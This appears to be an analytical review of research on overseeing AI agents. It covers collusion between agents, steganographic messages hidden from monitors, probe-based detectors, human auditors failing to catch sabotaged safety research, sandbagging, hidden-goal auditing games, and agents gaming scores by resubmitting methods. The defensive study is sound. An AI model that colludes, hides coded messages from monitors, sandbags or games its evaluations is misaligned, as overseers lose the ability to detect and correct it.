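Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without instruction, but the count of 11 is weak evidence. If the channel made no difference, about half the models would still show some increase, and 11 or more would do so almost a third of the time. In one message they present as unprompted collusion, an agent says which task it is taking and suggests that the two agents avoid duplicating work, which sounds like ordinary teamwork. They also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to communicate.

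Nakamura and colleagues' finding that agents' words and actions often differ is more useful for designing checks. Some agents planned to collude in their messages and then acted normally, while others gained an advantage without writing anything suspicious. Across the 19 models, collusion in messages had only a weak negative correlation with collusion in actions. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in control of shared resources could usually favour themselves while the overall result stayed near normal, so a reviewer who looked only at the final result would have missed it. Nakamura and colleagues recommend monitoring these powerful agents more closely, which in a tree would be the ones near the top.

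### A definition of hidden messages

Older definitions of steganography depend on whether a message differs statistically from innocent text. Applying them requires a sample of text known to be innocent, which nobody has for a model's reasoning. Some hidden messages are also statistically identical to ordinary ones.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, define hiding by its effect on decisions instead. A message is steganographic to the extent that it helps the intended receiver more than it helps a monitor, which they call the sentinel. The sentinel should have similar abilities but not know the code. Let *R*₀ and *R*₁ be the receiver's best average scores on some task without and with the message, and let *S*₀ and *S*₁ be the sentinel's. Then

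steganographic gap = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) − (*S*₁ − *S*₀).

If a message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the gap between their gains is 30 percentage points. Dividing this by the receiver's gain of 40 points gives a normalised gap of 0.75, which means the sentinel misses three quarters of the accuracy gain that the receiver gets from the message.

An auditor can measure how much more a coded message helps one model than another without knowing the code. The auditor intercepts the message, gives it to both models with a question whose answer is known, and scores their replies. In one experiment by Anwar and colleagues, a model trained to use code words kept track of a series of coin flips. Its written reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 points but that of the sentinel, a model without that training, by only about 4, which gives a normalised gap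 of 0.92. When the sentinel was a model that had learned a smaller set of code words, the gap fell to 0.29.

In another experiment, a model learned to write summaries of loan applications whose tone revealed the decision. An untrained model could predict the decision from these summaries just as accurately, so the gap was not positive and the definition excludes this case. Any capable model could read the information, so a monitor would only have had to look for it.

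The result depends heavily on what the auditor asks. In one test with partly encoded reasoning, the gap was near zero when the auditor asked for the solution to a problem, but large when the auditor asked whether the reasoning mentioned being under evaluation. The auditor must also be able to replay the message and test the response without lasting harm, and the message must affect behaviour soon enough for the test to detect the effect. Even then, a positive gap may only mean that the sentinel is less capable, and a receiver can hide a real gap by deliberately doing badly in the test. According to Anwar and colleagues, current models have early steganographic abilities and can use simple codes when people instruct or train them to, but do less well in more complex text.

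### Comparing a partner with an outsider

Denamganaï's October 2026 test examines how agents behave in their own task instead of asking them an auditor's question. If a message contains a code in its wording, rewording it should change what the intended partner does but not what an outsider does. The outsider is a fresh copy of the partner's model, with the same role and public history but without the partner's private instructions and notes. The test replays the original and reworded messages to both, measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much each one's actions change, and subtracts the outsider's change from the partner's.

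The experiment used a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all running on the same DeepSeek model. The table shows results for different arrangements between two of the sellers, with ten markets for each arrangement and 40 replayed messages for each gap.

| What the two sellers shared | Gap between partner and outsider | Markets flagged by a model that read every seller's messages |
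|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.015 | 9 of 10 |
| A joint reward | −0.012 | 10 of 10 |
| A joint reward, with intentions stated openly | −0.100 | 10 of 10 |
| A joint reward and a code | 0.590 | 6 of 10 |
| A code, with intentions also stated openly | 0.480 when they agreed, 0.525 when they conflicted | 9 of 10 |

The test clearly separated the markets with a code from those without one. The model that read the messages did not, because sellers who weren't colluding also talked about minimum prices. But the test detects only the use of a private code, which is one way to collude, and it did not flag the markets where the two sellers shared only a reward.

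The test also covered only one environment and one model. The sellers received the code as an instruction, a script wrote the coded messages, and the colluders did not adapt to the test. The test can't detect a code that depends on what a message means, because rewording preserves the meaning. The outsider also has the same weights as the partner, so if the copies learned a convention in training, the outsider knows it too and the gap shrinks. This limit matters especially for trees of copies. Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider from another company but has not yet tested one.

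### Looking inside the models

Some detectors use probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) attached a probe to every agent and combined the results into a score for the group. They trained the probes on 50 committee scenarios from their benchmark, NARCBench, and tested them on other tasks, including a card game in which agents colluded through hidden signals.

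AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random colluding group a higher score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance. In the card game, the best method for each of four models had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. Claude Sonnet, which read the transcripts and had examples to learn from, caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs. However, no method of combining the scores was best on every task, so a user would not know in advance which to choose. The probes also worked only partly when models colluded without being told to.

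In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found a serious flaw in this kind of evaluation. Every colluder in the benchmark had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could do well just by recognising the instruction. When they added agents who received the instruction and refused it, a probe trained by the NARCBench method could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Testing after the committee had voted also inflated the scores. At that point, a rule that only looked for votes for the colluders' option reached 0.99.

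They therefore tested detectors on 1,000 collusion attempts before the vote, with thresholds that flagged 1% of the groups that weren't colluding.

| Detector | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Probe trained by the NARCBench method | 6% |
| Better of two language models reading the public discussion | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents who chose freely whether to collude | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers among the honest examples | 86% |

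The 86% is misleading because this probe's AUROC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and private messages from the text the agents processed. The 45% is better evidence that a probe can detect a decision to collude, because that probe was trained on agents that had all received the same instruction. The researchers also trained the collusive aim into agents' weights and gave them no instruction. The probes detected these agents almost perfectly, but may have been detecting other traces of the training.

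Even a 1% false-alarm rate could use a lot of human time. Suppose a company runs 10,000 groups of agents a day and one in 1,000 colludes. A detector that catches 45% would find four or five of the ten colluding groups and raise about 100 false alarms. If each alarm took an hour to investigate, the company would need 13 full-time investigators, who would spend more than 95% of their time on honest groups.

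### The price of countermeasures

Rewording every message can remove codes that depend on exact wording. In the tree of 781 nodes, each of the 780 nodes below the top receives a question and returns an answer, for a total of 1,560 messages. Only eight of these are on the critical path, four going down and four coming back, so if each rewording takes ten seconds, the final answer arrives 80 seconds later.

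The effect on quality is less certain. In the coin-flip task, Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to reword the coded reasoning, which nearly closed the gap while preserving the receiver's performance, but they measured this on one artificial task. In Denamganaï's experiments, a model that checked the rewordings found that 9 of 240 had changed the meaning. At that rate, nearly 60 of the tree's messages would change meaning, though the checker made mistakes and some of the nine may have been fine. Denamganaï also cites earlier work in which rewording left room for about three hidden bits per kilobyte of text, and a single bit could be enough to tell a checker to approve something.

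The partner-against-outsider test requires far more computation. In the later markets, testing 160 messages took 7,360 model replies, or 46 per message. Testing all 1,560 messages in the tree would take about 72,000 replies, roughly 92 times as many as producing the 781 answers. A designer could test a sample, but even a tenth of the messages would take about nine times as many replies as producing the answers.

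Designers can also take Ought's idea of short messages further and limit workers to, for example, a number or one sentence, which also saves reviewers reading time. None of these collusion studies measured how quality changes as the limit tightens, so claims about the loss in capability so far rest mostly on argument. The loss should be small for a Tower of Hanoi position, which is already short and complete. In the transit comparison, a bare cost estimate would leave out the reasons that someone higher up needs to judge it. Ought's judges made mistakes because of missing context like this when they saw only short quotations from film reviews.

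Using differently trained models should reduce shared blind spots, but an outside model may be a weaker checker. Suppose a copy of the worker catches 90% of planted faults but only 50% of the worker's own, while an outside model catches 70% of both. A test with planted faults would favour the copy, even though the outside model would catch more of the worker's own faults. If the outside model caught only 40%, switching to it would mean catching fewer of them. This trade-off has been argued more than measured, and Nakamura and colleagues leave teams of different models mostly to future work. Probes also need access to a model's activations, which an outside supplier may not provide.

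People could read more of the models' messages, and the METR investigation gives some idea of the time and money this would take. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, but still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. One person reading 70,000 messages at a minute each would need nearly 1,200 hours. At the same speed, the tree's 1,560 messages would take 26 hours, compared with 25 minutes for judging a debate about its answer. Even then, the reader would probably miss a well-hidden message.

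## When people cannot tell good work from bad

Reading for longer or checking a larger sample doesn't help a reviewer who can't recognise the fault. This problem is especially serious in AI safety research, because leading AI companies plan to automate much of it and a wrong result can look just like a right one.

### Ninety minutes with a sabotaged experiment

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can tell honest safety research from sabotaged research. One expert carried out ten new experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach a wrong conclusion. The 25 auditors had the code, the results, a log of the work and the final report for each project they examined. They could use AI assistants and run as many of their own experiments as they liked, and they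 knew the chance of sabotage was 50%.

After 90 minutes on each project, the auditors' suspicions had an AUROC of 0.59, not significantly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The AUROC was 0.51 after 30 minutes, but the study was too small to show that the extra hour helped. When a project contained a planted flaw, only 17% of audits described it precisely enough to fix. Three to six people audited each project, but they all missed 16 of the 33 flaws entirely.

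If reviewers of the 781-node tree had a sensitivity of 0.17, a 10% audit would catch at least one of ten faults 16% of the time, versus 52% at a sensitivity of 0.7. More auditors would help somewhat, because different people found different flaws. With half credit for partial diagnoses, a single audit scored 22% on average, and all the audits of a project together scored 47%. To achieve that 47% in practice, someone would have to pick out the right diagnoses from the many wrong ones.

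Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws without running any experiments. It was probably better than the human auditors, though the difference was not statistically significant. One person did all the sabotage and knew the honest result in advance, so a real saboteur might do worse or use different tricks.

### Judgements that splitting leaves behind

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that automated safety research could be convincing but badly wrong even if no model deliberately undermines it. They consider a plan in which each generation of models studies the next, and people use the results to estimate how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys the new model, including for research into its own successor.

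Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success. Others are fuzzy, which means they lack clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. People are good at some fuzzy tasks, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. On others, their judgement is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues think safety research contains many such tasks. A company can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply to the model they care about.

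People still have to tell good work from bad when a task is split into subtasks. One subtask might be to decide how relevant an experiment on a specially trained test model is to the next real model. A reviewer could read that question in a minute, but a wrong answer could invalidate any assessment that relies on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate, iterated amplification and similar methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on every subtask.

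Experts often disagree about such verdicts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The committees were judging whether papers deserved publication, not whether a model was safe, but both decisions depend partly on how much an experiment shows. Adding reviewers averages out random disagreement but does not remove any bias they share.

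### Ten papers with one assumption

Even if every subtask has a sound answer, people can combine the answers wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose someone initially thinks the model is as likely to be scheming as not, and each of the ten papers reports a result twice as likely from a model that isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to 0.1%. If they depend so heavily on one assumption that together they count as a single piece of evidence, the odds are 2 to 1 and the probability is 33%. Another 90 papers that depended on it as heavily would leave the probability at 33%. Reviewers who checked each paper separately might find nothing wrong with any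 of them.

Bowkis and colleagues expect shared assumptions to be a bigger problem when models do the research than when humans do, because copies of a model share weights and training data. Training on human approval also favours work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people miss. Some may be mistakes a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as naming a scheming test's file in a way that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. The more papers there are, the harder it is to work out which ones depend on each other.

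Scientists usually correct shared errors by trying things out. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea because of experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. But a company that wrongly concludes that a model is safe may not find out until after deploying it, when the mistake could be catastrophic.

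Bowkis and colleagues show how this failure could happen but don't estimate how likely it is. They also acknowledge that many research errors by current models are fairly easy to catch.

Splitting a question may still be useful as long as people can judge each subtask more accurately than the whole, but the subtasks may have to be much easier. Suppose people judge the whole question correctly 60% of the time, and splitting it produces five judgements that must all be right. If errors are independent, people need to get each judgement right more than 90% of the time to do better than they would by judging the whole question. Whoever combines the judgements also has to know which of them depend on each other.

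Whether safety research can be split up this well is an open question. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying it with tasks that experts can grade but non-experts can't, to measure how much each oversight method helps the non-experts. They also suggest hiding errors in a collection of papers and recording which errors reviewers miss.

### Starting with research that experiments can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic. In a 2025 essay, he argues that companies should first automate the safety research that is easiest to evaluate, then use that research to get better at evaluating the rest.

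Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people judge it. People can judge some research by a numerical score, such as how often a model complies with harmful requests. In experimental sciences such as biology, they have to interpret results, but can test an interpretation by making predictions and running further experiments. In conceptual work, such as philosophy or planning an overall safety strategy, they can only think and argue. He considers the human record strong in experimental science and weak in conceptual work, where disagreements can last indefinitely.

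Much safety research is experimental, so he expects people to be able to evaluate it about as well as they evaluate physics or biology. Automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on oversight itself, such as testing many versions of debate or studying models' internal workings to learn when to trust an answer that nobody can check. People could judge a piece of work partly by what these experiments showed about the reliability of the model that produced it, instead of only by reading it.

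Carlsmith suggests that automated research could continue while people evaluate it, with people stepping in only when they see a problem. This would keep review from delaying the research, but it protects against errors only if people notice them.

Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues disagree mainly about how much progress people can make before they need help with conceptual work. Carlsmith accepts that a complete argument for a model's safety is partly conceptual, and that experiments might show even the best oversight methods don't go very far. But he is "cautiously optimistic" that people can build the first expert-level automated safety researchers without major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even experimental tasks that seem clear-cut involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what a model did, and that these affect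 the larger judgement of what an experiment shows.

Carlsmith also considers a frightening and temporary last resort, which is to get experimental research from models that might be scheming. This would require people to check the work reliably for sabotage. The auditors in the study by Shenoy and colleagues checked this kind of research and did little better than chance. Their failure matters less for Carlsmith's main plan, which relies on models that aren't trying to deceive anyone.

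### The same model on two kinds of research

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 gave Claude Opus 4.8 very different research tasks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes work at Anthropic on ten known failures, including deception and agreeing with users' false beliefs. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, and received a score based on several benchmarks for that failure. The score measured how much the method closed the gap between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance.

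The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures without significantly harming the general abilities that the researchers tested. The top-scoring methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

On all seven failures for which human researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing the results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost only about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

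The agents produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them, so other copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code before each run. A later review found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score. Claude Opus 4.8 also made the final decision on suspected cheating, so the review may have missed cheating that all the copies fail to recognize.

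Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data no longer resembles what it was built for. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. They surveyed the literature, fixed problems with the computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers with very little human help. The original authors then reviewed the results as if for a conference and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

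In both projects, the agent gave up its most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that couldn't settle the question. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised, and almost never recommended acceptance. The agent responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats instead of changing its approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way.

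The contrast fits Carlsmith's view that research is easier to automate when people can score it. But the experiments differed in other ways. The agents at Anthropic could make many short attempts and only had to improve on an untrained model, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for one long project good enough for a leading conference. Their study also covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them.

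The experts easily saw that the rejected papers were bad, so these papers are not examples of what Bowkis and colleagues fear most. But those experts had spent months on the same questions, and most people who review automated research won't have that advantage.

### Good behaviour and hidden aims

Better test scores show that a model behaves better in tests, but they don't establish its goals. A model whose goal is to be helpful and one whose goal is only to pass may behave identically whenever they detect signs of a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) cites evidence that leading models can detect evaluation and behave differently as a result.

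Auditors can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but that text may leave out what determined the answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to break safety restrictions overall, and reported about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a large simulation. The drop in flags probably reflects better behaviour in part, but it is weaker evidence of that if the monitor can detect less.

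OpenAI describes the model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer, and calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending its design until people could no longer follow models' reasoning at all. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

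### Auditing models with planted secrets

Researchers can measure how well audits work by training a model to hide something and asking auditors to find it. Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they hid some of their abilities during tests. The other three did not, but had odd, harmless habits meant to confuse the auditors. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

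For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) prepared 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to confess it. An AI agent acted as the auditor, investigating a model and then making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Audit | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, 160 person-hours | Test transcripts, prompting and the models' internal activations | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
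| Same team, 80 more person-hours | Also permission to train the models | 2 of 5 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, basic agent | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of audits |
| Same agent with its best tool | Also a second model that writes many varied openings for the audited model to continue | 58.0% of audits |

The 240 hours of expert work did no better than random guessing, which would get two or three of the five models right on average. At first, the human team accused all three honest models and missed one of the sandbaggers. Training was the most useful kind of access. Training on a single correct worked example was enough to bring out a sandbagger's full ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do might not need that proof, because training every model this way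 could remove the sandbagging without anyone having to detect it.

In AuditBench, tools that read or altered the models' internal activations did less well overall than the best prompting tools. Results also depended heavily on how the models had learned their hidden behaviours. Audits with the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time when the models had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The tool helped much less when they had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models also had the stronger training against revealing the behaviour. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

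Both studies used secrets that researchers had deliberately trained into the models. Taylor and colleagues say such models may be harder to catch than models that develop the same habit by accident, but that training may bring out their abilities more easily.

### Several imperfect audits

Defenders of audits can reply that nobody should rely on a single audit. OpenAI uses monitoring alongside other protections, and Carlsmith expects people to combine checks on a model's work with evidence about the model itself.

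Some evidence suggests that different audits complement each other. GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two of the planted research flaws that no human auditor had identified even partly. In AuditBench, reports from an automated testing tool helped the agent detect excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 with chat alone. But with the same reports, the agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 audits, down from 60 with chat alone.

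But audits can share blind spots, just as checkers can. Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous hidden aim, and that each of three audits misses 42% of these models, as the AuditBench agent did with its best tool, but never flags a safe one. If the audits miss models independently, a model that passes all three has a 0.8% chance of having such an aim. If all three miss the same models, the chance is 4.5%, the same as after a single audit. A model that could recognise tests might pass all three by behaving well in each and keeping its aim out of its written reasoning.

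Auditors can reduce this risk by using methods that don't depend on the model's behavior or written output, such as probes of its internal activations. But very different methods can share a weakness. Taylor and colleagues' first team gave the honest models harmless habits that caused errors both in people's reading of the transcripts and in the probes' results. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but their false alarms left the auditors unsure whether to trust them. When audits conflict, someone has to decide which to believe, which is itself a fuzzy task.
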